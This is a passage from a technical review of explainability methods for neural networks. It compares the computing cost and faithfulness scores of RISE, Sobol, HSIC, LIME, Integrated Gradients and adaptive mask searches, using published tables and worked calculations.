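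Sobol needs $N(d+2)$ evaluations for $d$ regions because it runs separate comparisons for each region. With $N = 32$ rows of masks, a 7 × 7 grid takes 32 × 51 = 1,632 evaluations, an 11 × 11 grid takes 3,936 and a 14 × 14 grid takes 6,336.

Novello and colleagues claim that $N$ evaluations are enough for HSIC to reach an estimation error of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, where Sobol needs $N(d+2)$, because HSIC uses the same evaluations for all regions. The claim is right about the rate but overstates the practical advantage. On the same 7 × 7 grid, Sobol with its usual 32 rows takes 1,632 evaluations, only slightly more than the 1,536 of the accurate version of HSIC. Most of the difference between 3,936 and 1,536 in the table comes from the finer grid that Fel and colleagues chose.

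The claimed rate also applies to the absolute error, while each region's effect shrinks as the grid gets finer. If $d$ regions contribute equally and independently to the score, each causes only $1/d$ of its variance. As in the linear model of the previous section, the relative error then grows with $\sqrt{d/N}$, so a grid with four times as many cells needs about four times as many masks for the same relative precision. The Sobol method's comparisons avoid the noise from other regions but need separate runs for each region, so the number of runs grows at the same rate.

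### Convergence tests

Fel and colleagues used 500 ImageNet pictures to test how quickly Sobol and RISE maps stabilize as the number of evaluations grows. They ran both methods with a 7 × 7 grid on EfficientNet, a convolutional network designed to run fast. For each picture and method, they made a reference map with 10,000 evaluations and compared it with maps made with fewer evaluations, using Spearman's rank correlation. This correlation is 1 if two maps rank the regions in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

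| Evaluations | Sobol against its own reference | RISE against its own reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 7,000 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

Sobol's correlations also varied less from picture to picture. Similar tests on ResNet50V2, VGG16 and MobileNetV2 gave the same order of the two methods.

Novello and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with HSIC added. They used 100 ImageNet pictures, EfficientNet, a 7 × 7 grid and a reference of 13,000 evaluations for each method. HSIC approached its reference much faster than Sobol and RISE approached theirs, but they published only the curves, not the underlying values. They call the reference "asymptotical", in quotation marks, because 13,000 evaluations only approximate the limit.

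A noisy reference lowers the correlation for every map compared with it. Suppose that two independent maps of the same picture use $n$ and $m$ masks. Let $a$ be the random variance that a single mask contributes, divided by the variance of the true map across its regions. The expected correlation (strictly, of the values rather than the ranks) is then about

$$r(n, m) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + a/n)(1 + a/m)}}$$

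Even a perfect map would score only $1/\sqrt{1 + a/m}$ against the reference. If random error alone explained RISE's score of 0.73 at 7,000 masks, $a$ would be about 3,100 and a perfect map would score 0.87. RISE's low score therefore reflects errors in the reference as well as in the map being tested.

The same calculation predicts a correlation of 0.43 at 1,000 masks, well below the measured 0.65, so RISE's curve is flatter than a single value of $a$ allows. This is probably because the curve averages over two kinds of image. When one region dominates, the ranking of regions settles within a few hundred masks, but when the regions hardly differ, their ranking is still mostly chance after 10,000. Plotting the curve for individual images would test this explanation.

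If the shorter run reuses masks from the reference, the two maps will correlate even if both are pure noise. When 7,000 masks out of 10,000 are the same, this correlation is $\sqrt{0.7}$, or 0.84. RISE's 0.73 is lower, so its shorter run probably used new masks. Sobol's masks come from a deterministic sequence, so a short run repeats the start of a long one unless the user randomises the sequence. Some of Sobol's 0.97 may therefore come from shared masks.

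The rank correlation also weights the order of unimportant regions as much as the order of important ones. RISE ranks irrelevant regions in a random order that changes with each new set of masks, whereas Sobol gives exactly zero to a region that never changes the score, whatever the masks. This is an advantage of Sobol, but a user who looks only at the brightest part of the heatmap will hardly notice it.

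A map can agree with its own reference without being faithful. A method that always marked the centre of the picture would score 1 after a single evaluation. Jia and colleagues found a similar case with Grad-CAM, which uses no random masks and gives the same map on every run. For one of their networks, it placed a nearly identical blob in the upper left corner of every wafer, in all nine classes. The maps' correlation with the defect positions averaged 0.04, which they could not distinguish from zero. A convergence test can't detect an error that every run repeats, such as the effect of an unsuitable replacement value.

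### Getting more from each evaluation

Low-discrepancy masks, such as the quasi-Monte Carlo masks in Sobol, can reduce the number of evaluations needed. For smooth functions of a few variables, they can bring the error down almost in proportion to $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt{N}$. Images are a less favourable case, because in Sobol's default setting 32 rows have to cover two sets of 121 regions, which is enough to treat each region evenly but not all the combinations. The test by Fel and colleagues doesn't isolate the gain from these masks, because Sobol differed from RISE in both its masks and its way of calculating importance. A fair test would run the Sobol calculation twice, once with low-discrepancy masks and once with ordinary random ones. Fel and colleagues did find that half of their default budget gave almost the same deletion score.

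HSIC uses Latin hypercube sampling, a related technique that divides the range of each variable into $N$ equal intervals and draws one value from each. If a region is visible whenever its value exceeds one half, it appears in exactly half of the masks. All regions therefore have equal coverage by design, which avoids the coverage error.

Another option at $p = 0.5$ is to pair each mask with its complement, which shows what the first mask hid. Every region then has exactly equal coverage, and interactions between two regions cancel out. But if the regions' effects simply add up, the complement measures the same effects again and adds no new information, so the number of independent masks falls by half.

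A linear fit can produce a more stable map from the same model evaluations. When all masks have equal weight, LIME's regression estimates the Banzhaf values, which also determine the ranking in RISE. The regression fits the effects of all regions together, so one region's effect no longer adds noise to another's estimate. The only remaining noise comes from the part of the score that a linear model cannot represent.

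The table below uses the variance formulas to calculate how many model evaluations the two earlier examples need to reduce the random error of an irrelevant region, measured against the mean score, to 0.005.

| Use of the masks, $p = 0.5$ | Four-region picture | Five goldfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RISE formula | 13,200 | 38,800 |
| Division by actual coverage | 5,100 | 1,200 |
| Complementary pairs | 10,000 | 1,300 |
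| Linear fit | 100 | 1,000 |

In the four-region picture, the regions mostly act independently, so the linear fit removes nearly all the noise. Complementary pairs do worse there than dividing by actual coverage. With the goldfish, the score depends mainly on interactions between regions, and the three improved methods differ little. A real network will usually fall between these two cases. Dividing by actual coverage is the safest of the three methods because it works with any masks. The linear fit needs many more masks than regions, and it also needs fixed regions, so the user would have to give up RISE's random shifts.

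### Adaptive and coarse-to-fine masks

The methods above for reducing the number of evaluations all choose masks without using the model's scores. An adaptive method instead uses the first scores to decide which masks to try next. In 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues listed choosing masks more intelligently as future work. In 2026, Gu and colleagues published measurements for several adaptive searches on images divided into 64 superpixels.

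In one test with Qwen2.5-VL-3B on RePOPE, the full greedy search took about 4,100 model runs per picture, roughly twice the 2,080 masks it has to compare, which would fit two runs per mask. PhaseWin took about 2,060 runs and TRACE about 165. The insertion score, which is high if revealing only a few regions restores the answer's probability, fell from 0.81 for the greedy search to 0.78 for PhaseWin and 0.76 for TRACE. TRACE thus kept most of the insertion score with about 4% of the runs. However, its output is a set of ten regions, so a user who needs a graded map of the whole picture has to continue with another method.

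TRACE gained little from using more than 160 masks. In a smaller test on 100 pictures with the image model CLIP ViT-L/14, a greedy search started from TRACE's result. The final insertion score was 0.841 with 40 sampled masks, 0.854 with 80, 0.872 with 160 (the default) and 0.873 with 320. The whole procedure took 3,733 runs, while the greedy search alone took 4,112 and scored 0.839. Starting from random regions reduced the number of runs by about as much but scored only 0.825 to 0.827. This suggests that the search needs fewer runs because fewer regions are left to search, while the higher score comes from TRACE's choice of the first regions.

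CoPAIR works from coarse to fine. By default, it tests 16 groups of superpixels and 91 pairs of groups, whereas testing every pair of superpixels would take 2,016 runs. In the RePOPE test, CoPAIR needed about 142 runs in all, slightly fewer than TRACE, but its masks corrected 84% of the wrong answers, compared with 94% for TRACE.

The sets of regions found this way are less stable than one would expect from their scores. When Gu and colleagues used TRACE to find the best six regions instead of the best four, the top four of the six shared on average only 43% of their members with the original four. That is far above the roughly 6% expected by chance, but many different masks evidently reach similar scores. Anyone who shows such a mask to a user should repeat the search with another random seed and with a slightly different number of regions.

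Adaptive masks also cannot be used directly in the RISE formula. If the search leaves a promising region visible more often, and mostly together with other promising regions, the average no longer estimates the same quantity as under the original scheme. Weighting each mask by its probability under the original scheme divided by its probability under the adaptive one corrects this. But these weights become very uneven as the search concentrates on a few masks, and a handful of runs then determines the map.

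### A stopping rule based on two halves

The number of masks a picture needs depends on the picture, so a fixed budget is too large for some and too small for others. Comparing two independent halves of the sample shows how far the map has settled, and it costs no extra evaluations because both halves go into the final map:

1. Draw two independent sets of masks, for instance 1,000 each, with the same settings.
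2. Make one map from each set, dividing by the actual coverage.
3. Take one value per grid cell from each map and calculate the correlation $r$ between the two maps. Neighbouring pixels are almost copies of each other, so using all of them would add little information.
4. If $r$ has reached the target, average the two maps and stop. Otherwise double both sets and compare again.

The formula for two independent maps also gives the expected correlation between the combined map and the one that infinitely many masks would produce:

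$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{2r}{1 + r}}$$

If two maps, each computed from half of the evaluations, correlate at 0.5, the combined map should correlate at 0.82 with the map that unlimited evaluations would produce. That figure should rise to 0.94 if the halves correlate at 0.8, and to 0.97 if they correlate at 0.9. A target correlation of 0.9 between the halves is therefore strict enough for most heatmaps.

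The same formula predicts how many masks a target $r^*$ will take:

$$N^* = N\,\frac{r^*\,(1 - r)}{r\,(1 - r^*)}$$

If 2,000 masks in total give a correlation of 0.6 and the target is 0.9, the predicted requirement is 12,000 masks. This figure is rough because a correlation of 0.6 calculated from 49 cells is uncertain by about 0.09, so the true requirement could easily be anywhere from 8,000 to 17,000. Because of this uncertainty, a user who checks after every few masks will eventually pass the target by luck. Checking only when the number of masks has doubled, and requiring two passes in a row, makes this less likely.

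The two sets must be independent. With low-discrepancy masks, each set needs its own randomisation, because neighbouring stretches of one sequence are designed to complement each other. The user should also set a maximum number of evaluations in advance. If hiding any one region hardly changes the score, the regions' effects barely differ, and the correlation can stay low even after tens of thousands of masks. A heatmap would stretch these tiny differences over its whole colour range, so it is better to report the spread between the two sets and leave the regions unranked.

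## How can the computing cost be compared fairly?

Counting model evaluations is enough to compare two gradient-free methods on the same model. Gradient-based methods also run backward passes, so comparing them with gradient-free methods requires a unit that covers both forward and backward passes. Depending on the unit, RISE needs 4,000 times or about 425 times as much computation as a plain gradient.

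### What a backward pass costs

Most of the computation in a forward or backward pass is multiplication by the weights. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so a forward pass through it takes a million multiplications. The backward pass uses each weight again, which takes another million. A backward pass to the input therefore takes roughly as much computation as a forward pass, and a gradient, which needs both, takes about as much as two forward passes. A training step takes about as much as three, because it also needs a derivative for every weight. A saliency map doesn't need those derivatives, but some software computes them anyway unless the user switches this off.

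The backward pass also needs more memory, because it uses the intermediate values of the forward pass. In VGG16, the convolutional layers produce 13.5 million of these values per picture, or 54 megabytes at four bytes each. A forward pass alone can discard a layer's values once the next layer has used them, so it needs at most about 26 megabytes. The difference grows with the number of layers.

Memory affects speed because it limits how many pictures a graphics processor can handle at once. Masked pictures don't depend on one another, so the processor can run them in large batches. The noisy copies in SmoothGrad and the steps of Integrated Gradients are also independent, but they must run in smaller batches. A method that improves a mask step by step must finish each step before starting the next.

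Each unit of computing cost leaves something out. The number of passes is the same on every computer, but it doesn't account for batching. Counting arithmetic operations also allows comparisons between models of different sizes, but it predicts running time poorly because a processor that handles one picture at a time is mostly idle. Running time measures how long the user waits, but it depends on the hardware, batch size and code quality. For a model behind a paid interface, the price per query matters most. At a tenth of a cent per query, a RISE map with 8,000 masks would cost \$8 and an HSIC map with 764 masks \$0.76, however fast the provider's computers are.

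### Forward-pass equivalents

Nielsen and colleagues measure efficiency in passes. They report one forward and one backward pass for the plain gradient, gradient times input and Grad-CAM, and 50 to 200 steps for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. If a backward pass counts as one forward pass, all methods can be compared on one scale. The budgets for the gradient-free methods are the published ones from the previous section.

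| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Forward-pass equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | part of 1 | between 1 and 2 |
| Plain gradient, gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, 50 samples | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Integrated Gradients, 300 steps | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| HSIC, efficient version | 764 | 0 | 764 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| HSIC, accurate version | 1,536 | 0 | 1,536 |
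| Sobol | 3,936 | 0 | 3,936 |
| RISE, VGG16 | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| RISE, ResNet-50 | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |

Every gradient-based method in the table needs less computation than every gradient-free one, by a factor ranging from 1.3 to more than 4,000. This order doesn't always hold, though. Integrated Gradients with 100 steps takes the equivalent of 200 model runs, while TRACE takes roughly 165, although TRACE gives no graded map.

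The counts in the table are also for a map of only one class. A backward pass starts from a single target score, so every further class needs new backward passes, whereas a gradient-free method can reuse its model runs for all classes. Integrated Gradients with 50 steps takes 50 + 50$c$ equivalents for $c$ classes. This is more than the efficient version of HSIC takes when there are at least 15 classes, and more than RISE with 8,000 masks takes when there are at least 160.

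### Two timing tables

Fel et al. and Novello et al. both timed explanations of ResNet-50, averaging over 100 maps, but they used different graphics processors and software.

| Method | Tesla P100, 2021 (seconds) | RTX 8000, 2022 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.015 | – |
| Plain gradient | 0.031 | 0.360 |
| Gradient times input | – | 0.023 |
| SmoothGrad | – | 0.063 |
| Integrated Gradients | – | 1.024 |
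| HSIC, efficient version | – | 0.956 |
| HSIC, accurate version | – | 1.668 |
| KernelSHAP | – | 4.097 |
| LIME | – | 6.480 |
| Sobol | 6.381 | 5.254 |
| RISE | 13.19 | 8.427 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 26.48 | – |

The 2021 column is consistent with the pass counts. RISE ran 8,000 masked pictures at 607 per second, and Sobol ran 3,936 at 617 per second, so forward passes account for nearly all of the time. The plain gradient needs only about two passes' worth of arithmetic, but it took as long as 19 masked pictures. RISE therefore took about 425 times as long as the plain gradient, rather than the 4,000 times that the arithmetic alone would suggest. The likely reason is that the masked pictures ran in batches of 64, which use the processor far more efficiently than a single picture does. Fel and colleagues add that larger batches would reduce the times further.

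Gradient-based methods aren't always faster than gradient-free ones. Extremal Perturbation uses gradients but took twice as long as RISE, because it optimises a mask for each picture over many successive steps.

The timings in the 2022 column can't all be right. Gradient times input is the plain gradient plus one multiplication per input value, yet it was 16 times faster. SmoothGrad averaged 80 gradients in less than a fifth of the time listed for one. Sobol and RISE ran faster on the RTX 8000 than on the P100, but the plain gradient took 12 times as long. The cause must be the implementation or the measurement. It may be start-up time, since software often compiles a network when it first runs. If Novello and colleagues timed the plain gradient first, a single 34-second delay averaged over 100 maps would explain the difference.

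Newer timings have similar problems. *AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) lists the nominal computation for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients as 50 times that of the plain gradient, because each uses 50 gradients. On ResNet-18, however, they took only about 9 and 12 times as long (103.50 and 131.98 milliseconds, against 11.04 for the plain gradient). The same table lists the plain gradient again under another name, at 20.33 milliseconds. Since timings for the same calculation differ by a factor of 1.8 within one table, smaller differences between methods mean little.

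### Does HSIC close the cost gap?

Novello and colleagues claim that HSIC bridges the efficiency gap between black-box and white-box methods, because its efficient version took 0.956 seconds and Integrated Gradients took 1.024. That 7% difference is much smaller than the errors in the same column. The time for Integrated Gradients is also doubtful, because 1.024 seconds would be enough for 1,300 gradients at the speed listed for SmoothGrad. The accurate version of HSIC was slower than Integrated Gradients even on these figures.

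How much more computation HSIC needs than a gradient-based method depends on the method and its number of steps. The efficient version of HSIC needs as much computation as Integrated Gradients with 382 steps, so it comes close only to Integrated Gradients near the top of the 20 to 300 steps that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. It needs nearly eight times as much computation as Integrated Gradients with 50 steps and 382 times as much as a plain gradient. In running time, it took 15 times as long as SmoothGrad and 42 times as long as gradient times input.

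The comparison with RISE, which took almost nine times as long, is more reliable. But HSIC is faster mostly because it runs the model less often, and RISE with 764 masks would take about as long. Judging the methods themselves requires giving them the same amount of computation and comparing the quality of their results.

### A budget of 1,000 passes for every method

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, did this for text classifiers. Each method could spend at most 1,000 passes, with forward and backward passes counted together. The budget also had to cover the evaluation of the result:

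- LIME used 996 forward passes for its map and 4 for the evaluation.
- Integrated Gradients used 498 forward and 498 backward passes, plus 4 for the evaluation.
- The plain gradient used one forward and one backward pass, since it has no use for more.
- Most of the search methods used all 1,000 forward passes. They compute the evaluation score at every step, so they don't need a separate evaluation.

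In this study, an explanation is a set of words that makes up 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the text, which is why there are four evaluation passes. Sufficiency is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the input contains only these words, and lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the fall when the input contains everything except these words, and higher is better. Hase and colleagues averaged each score over the four lengths.

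The experiments used 500 test texts from each of six collections. SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews, and in SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In BoolQ, FEVER, MultiRC and Evidence Inference, the model uses a longer document to answer a question or check a claim. Documents in Evidence Inference average about 480 words. The methods could hide parts of the document but not the question or claim.

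The study compared LIME and the gradient-based methods with several searches:

- Random Search tries random sets of words and keeps the best one.
- Parallel Local Search starts from ten random sets. In each, it repeatedly exchanges a visible word for a hidden one and keeps the change if the score improves. It never tests the same set twice.
- Ordered Search spends 250 passes on LIME, adds up LIME's scores for each possible set, and tests the sets in that order with the remaining 750.
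- Gradient Search adjusts each word's chance of being kept by gradient descent.
- Taylor Search uses gradients to predict which exchange of two words will help most.
- Anchors, an earlier method, looks for words that preserve the prediction even when other words change.

Every classifier was a BERT-Base model. For each collection, Hase and colleagues trained ten models on the original texts and ten on the same texts plus a masked copy of each, with most of its words hidden at random and the label unchanged. They reasoned that an ordinary model has never learned from heavily masked text, so its answers to such text depend partly on accidents such as its random starting weights. The extra training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points. Only someone who can train the model can use this approach, which rules out most users of a closed interface.

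The table gives comprehensiveness in percentage points for the models trained on masked inputs. The last two columns show Parallel Local Search at two budgets.

| Collection | Integrated Gradients | LIME | Local search, 1,000 passes per length | Local search, 250 passes per length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | – | 45.75 | 49.25 | 49.08 |
| SNLI | 43.22 | 75.34 | 86.18 | 84.57 |
| BoolQ | 12.20 | 36.25 | 47.80 | 31.98 |
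| FEVER | 13.69 | 22.06 | 24.07 | 15.22 |
| MultiRC | 11.84 | 28.57 | 26.96 | 17.46 |
| Evidence Inference | 20.87 | 33.97 | 38.71 | 25.27 |

LIME beat Integrated Gradients in all 20 comparisons, which covered two scores, two kinds of training and the five collections that included both methods. A larger budget would probably not have helped Integrated Gradients, which already had 498 steps. Both scores are computed by hiding words, which LIME also does, and this may have favoured LIME. The plain gradient did far worse than either method, with a comprehensiveness between 1 and 7 points.

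Parallel Local Search was the only method that consistently beat Random Search. Random Search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of the ten main comparisons. However, the searches optimise the same score used to evaluate them, while LIME and Integrated Gradients do not.

The main comparison also gave the searches more passes than LIME. A search must be rerun for each explanation length, so four lengths took 4,000 passes, while one LIME map provides all four sets of words. Hase and colleagues acknowledged this and repeated the test with 250 passes per length. Parallel Local Search then did worse than LIME in all four collections with long documents. Across both scores and both kinds of training, the searches were significantly better than LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons and significantly worse in 8. So the better method for long documents can depend on whether the budget applies to one explanation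 or to all four.

Methods given equal numbers of passes also differed in running time. For 500 Evidence Inference texts and one explanation length, LIME took 2.5 hours, Parallel Local Search 5, Integrated Gradients 11 and Anchors 17, while the plain gradient took 2.5 minutes. Hase and colleagues note that batching makes a large difference. Parallel Local Search runs its ten searches together, whereas Gradient Search handles one input at a time. They prefer to measure computing cost in passes but advise practitioners to compare times too.

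### Costs outside the budget

Most published computing budgets leave out tuning. Hase and colleagues tried 28 values across Gradient Search's six settings. If each trial used 100 texts and 1,000 passes per text, tuning took 2.8 million passes, as many as explaining 2,800 texts. They tried only four values of one setting for Parallel Local Search, and ran LIME with its default settings. Novello and colleagues tested HSIC on 1,000 pictures, with six grid sizes and 27 runs per size. At 764 passes per map, that would be more than 120 million passes. Later users can adopt the published settings without repeating the tuning, but a new model or a new kind of picture may need different ones. Uneven tuning also distorts a comparison, because a method may win only because it was tuned more.

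Repeated runs also add computation that is easy to overlook. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients give the same map every time, but users of a random-mask method need to check that its map has settled. Random-mask methods and Integrated Gradients both need further runs to measure how much the map depends on the replacement value. With three replacement values, RISE goes from 8,000 passes to 24,000, and Integrated Gradients with 50 steps goes from the equivalent of 100 passes to 300.

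A method can also move computation into training, by training a second network to predict the maps. Each new map then takes a single pass. Suppose the training takes as much computation as a million forward passes. The second network then saves computation overall after 125 pictures compared with RISE using 8,000 masks, but only after about 10,000 compared with Integrated Gradients using 50 steps. The training can rely on queries alone, so this also works for closed models. But the second network can make mistakes of its own, and the owner has to retrain it whenever the original model changes.

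Katakam tested an extreme version, which averages the squared gradient over the training pictures and returns this average as the map for every new picture. Looking up the average takes 0.02 milliseconds, but computing it from the 3,962 training pictures would take about 44 seconds at the measured speed of one gradient, as long as computing 330 Integrated Gradients maps. In tests on tiny pictures with a known pattern, the average located the pattern when it always appeared in the same place, but failed when it moved. The average describes the model's general behavior and can't explain an individual prediction.

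### Cost–quality curves

A single result per method doesn't show how much of the computation was necessary. Fel and colleagues ran Sobol on ResNet50V2 with eight computing budgets and measured the deletion score, which is lower if the target score falls quickly as pixels are removed in the map's order. The table combines five of these results with the scores they reported for other methods on the same network. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients used 80 samples each.

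| Method | Forward-pass equivalents | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2 | 0.174 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 0.140 |
| SmoothGrad | 160 | 0.130 |
| Integrated Gradients | 160 | 0.123 |
| Sobol | 492 | 0.151 |
| Sobol | 984 | 0.140 |
| Sobol | 1,476 | 0.132 |
| Sobol | 1,968 | 0.123 |
| Sobol | 3,936 | 0.121 |
| RISE | 8,000 | 0.127 |

At its default budget of 3,936 passes, Sobol looks slightly better than Integrated Gradients. It needed 984 passes to match gradient times input, which uses 2, and 1,968 to match Integrated Gradients, which uses 160. There is only one result for Integrated Gradients, so it might have done as well with fewer steps.

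In the test by Novello and colleagues on ResNet-50, HSIC scored 0.106 with 764 passes and 0.105 with 1,536, compared with 0.138 for Integrated Gradients. HSIC needed more computation but scored better, and Integrated Gradients might not match it even with more steps. These scores shouldn't be plotted on the same curve as Sobol's, because the two tests used different versions of the network and different replacement colours.

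Which method scores higher can also depend on the computing budget. On FEVER, with models trained on masked inputs and 250 passes per length, Random Search reached a comprehensiveness of 16.58 and Parallel Local Search reached 15.22, a difference within the margin of error. With 1,000 passes, Parallel Local Search was clearly better, at 24.07 compared with 18.84, but a test at 250 passes would have given no reason to prefer it.

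A fair test would run every method on the same model and inputs at several budgets, for instance doubling from 2 equivalents to 8,000. It would tune each method with equal effort on inputs not used in the test, give each the largest batch that fits in memory, and exclude the first run from the timing. Separate plots of quality against passes and against seconds would distinguish the computation a method needs from how efficiently it is implemented.

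## How is faithfulness scored, and which methods score best?

Comparing methods at equal compute also requires a score for the quality of each map. Nobody knows which pixels a network uses, so there is no correct map to compare with. Most studies instead hide or reveal pixels in the order the map ranks them and record how the model's output changes. Petsiuk and colleagues published two widely used tests of this kind, deletion and insertion, with RISE in 2018.

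### Deletion and insertion

Deletion assumes that a model's score will fall quickly when it loses the pixels it relies on. For one picture and one map, the steps are:

1. Rank all pixels by their scores in the map.
2. Run the model on the whole picture and record the probability of the class.
3. Set the next few highest-ranked pixels to a fixed value, run the model again and record the probability.
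4. Repeat step 3 until no original pixels remain.
5. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed. The deletion score is the area under this curve, and lower is better.

Insertion starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores the original pixels, again from the highest-ranked to the lowest. The insertion score is the area under the resulting curve, and higher is better. Studies average both scores over many pictures.

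The four-region picture with the target score $f = 0.1 + 0.6a + 0.2ab$ is small enough that we can do this by hand. Each step removes or adds one region, a quarter of the picture.

| Test and order | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion: A, B, C, D | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Deletion: B, A, C, D | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Insertion: A, B, C, D | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
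| Insertion: B, A, C, D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 |

Each quarter adds its width times the average of the values at its two ends. For the first row this gives 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.20. Only the order of the regions affects the score, so Occlusion, RISE and Sobol, which all rank A first and B second, would score the same here.

If both tests use the same replacement value, reversing a map's order swaps its two scores. Deleting regions from least to most important produces the same pictures as inserting them from most to least important, but in reverse order. The order D, C, B, A therefore has a deletion score of 0.75 and an insertion score of 0.20. For the same reason, a random order should score about the same on both tests (0.46 in this example).

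In the deletion test, Petsiuk and colleagues set pixels to a constant, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. In the insertion test, they started from a blurred copy of the image, because pixels revealed on a plain canvas form sharp-edged shapes that can mislead the network. They mention that the blurred start raises the insertion scores of all methods.

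Both areas also depend on how confident the network is. Petsiuk and colleagues say that the scores are better on ResNet-50 than on VGG16 because ResNet-50 is the better classifier, but this is true only of insertion. RISE's deletion score was worse on ResNet-50 (0.108) than on VGG16 (0.098). Higher probabilities tend to raise both curves, which improves the insertion score and worsens the deletion score. The scores are therefore comparable only between maps of the same network.

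The tests can also measure a different score from the one the map explains. Novello and colleagues define their attribution methods for the logit but run the tests on the probability. Deleting a region that affects only a rival class's logit can then change the target class's probability, even though the map correctly ranks that region as irrelevant to the target logit.

### μFidelity and the pointing game

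μFidelity takes the size of the map's scores into account, not just their order. The test hides random sets of pixels and measures whether sets with a higher total in the map cause a larger fall in the target score:

$$\mu\mathrm{Fidelity} = \mathop{\mathrm{Corr}}_{|u| = k}\Big(\sum_{i \in u} M_i,\ f(x) - f(x_{\setminus u})\Big)$$

Here $u$ is a random set of $k$ input values, $M_i$ is the map's score for value $i$, and $x_{\setminus u}$ is the picture with that set hidden. The result is a correlation, so 1 is the best possible value. All sets have the same size, so adding a constant to the map, such as the offset in RISE maps, doesn't change the correlation. In the four-region picture with one region hidden at a time, Occlusion would score exactly 1, because its map consists of the same drops in the target score. RISE would score 0.99 and Sobol 0.98.

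Scores are much lower on real networks. Novello and colleagues hid 20% of the input at a time on 1,000 ImageNet images, and no method scored above 0.23. The best method differed by network: Sobol and SmoothGrad tied on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM with different weights) led on VGG16, HSIC on EfficientNet and the plain gradient on MobileNetV2. Few of these differences are reliable, because the error bars are about ±0.03.

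The pointing game tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. A map scores a hit if its highest point lies inside the box a person drew around the object, and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is the share of hits, averaged over object classes. Fel and colleagues point out that the test fails when the model's prediction is wrong, because a map that correctly shows the cause of the error then counts as a miss.

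In 2018, RISE reached 87.3% with VGG16 on Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with hand-drawn boxes, and 50.7% on the harder MS COCO. The best white-box method in the comparison reached 80.0% and 49.6%. With ResNet-50, RISE reached 88.9% and 55.6%, close to the leading scores of 90.6% and 58.4% from CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM.

Fel and colleagues added a control that points at the centre of every picture without running a model. It scores 69.6% on Pascal VOC and 27.8% on MS COCO, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. It beat one of the white-box methods in their table. Their own implementation of RISE reached 86.4% accuracy for ResNet-50 on Pascal VOC, 2.5 points below the figure in the RISE paper.

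### Which methods lead on deletion?

The RISE paper compared four methods on ImageNet. Each cell gives the deletion score and then the insertion score.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 / 0.677 | 0.109 / 0.615 |
| Occlusion, 64-pixel patches | 0.142 / 0.662 | 0.116 / 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 / 0.694 | 0.101 / 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 / 0.727 | 0.098 / 0.666 |

RISE scored best in all four comparisons but used the most computation. On ResNet-50, it needed eight times as many model runs as LIME and about 18 times as many as Occlusion, which moved its patches eight pixels at a time. Its lead over LIME on VGG16 deletion was only 0.003, and its score varied with a standard deviation of 0.0025 when Petsiuk and colleagues repeated the run with new masks. Grad-CAM was the only gradient-based method in this table, so the results are little evidence about other gradient-based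 methods.

Fel and colleagues (2021) tested more gradient-based methods on 2,000 ImageNet pictures, and Novello and colleagues (2022) did so on 1,000. Each cell in the next table gives the 2021 deletion score, followed by the 2022 score.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.235 / – | 0.168 / – | 0.124 / – | 0.137 / – |
| Plain gradient | 0.174 / 0.158 | 0.134 / 0.120 | 0.105 / 0.091 | 0.125 / 0.113 |
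| Gradient times input | 0.140 / 0.153 | 0.096 / 0.116 | 0.093 / 0.084 | 0.103 / 0.110 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.123 / 0.138 | 0.095 / 0.114 | 0.091 / 0.078 | 0.093 / 0.096 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.130 / 0.127 | 0.106 / 0.128 | 0.094 / 0.094 | 0.098 / 0.088 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.141 / – | 0.118 / – | 0.130 / – | 0.122 / – |
| Occlusion | 0.350 / – | 0.357 / – | 0.252 / – | 0.357 / – |
| LIME | – / 0.186 | – / 0.258 | – / 0.186 | – / 0.148 |
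| KernelSHAP | – / 0.185 | – / 0.165 | – / 0.164 | – / 0.149 |
| RISE | 0.127 / 0.114 | 0.121 / 0.106 | 0.119 / 0.113 | 0.114 / 0.115 |
| Sobol | 0.121 / 0.121 | 0.109 / 0.109 | 0.104 / 0.104 | 0.107 / 0.107 |
| HSIC, accurate version | – / 0.105 | – / 0.099 | – / 0.094 | – / 0.093 |

In Fel and colleagues' 2021 tests, Sobol beat RISE on all four networks with half as many model runs. It also beat Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, but only by 0.002. Fel and colleagues give no error bars, but those of Novello and colleagues are mostly between ±0.003 and ±0.006, so a lead of 0.002 means little, even though the 2021 tests used twice as many pictures. On the other three networks, Sobol lost to Integrated Gradients by 0.013 or 0.014, and it also lost to gradient times input and SmoothGrad.

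On ResNet-50, Sobol scored 0.151 with its smallest budget of 492 runs. Its improvement over a random order was about three quarters as large as with its full budget.

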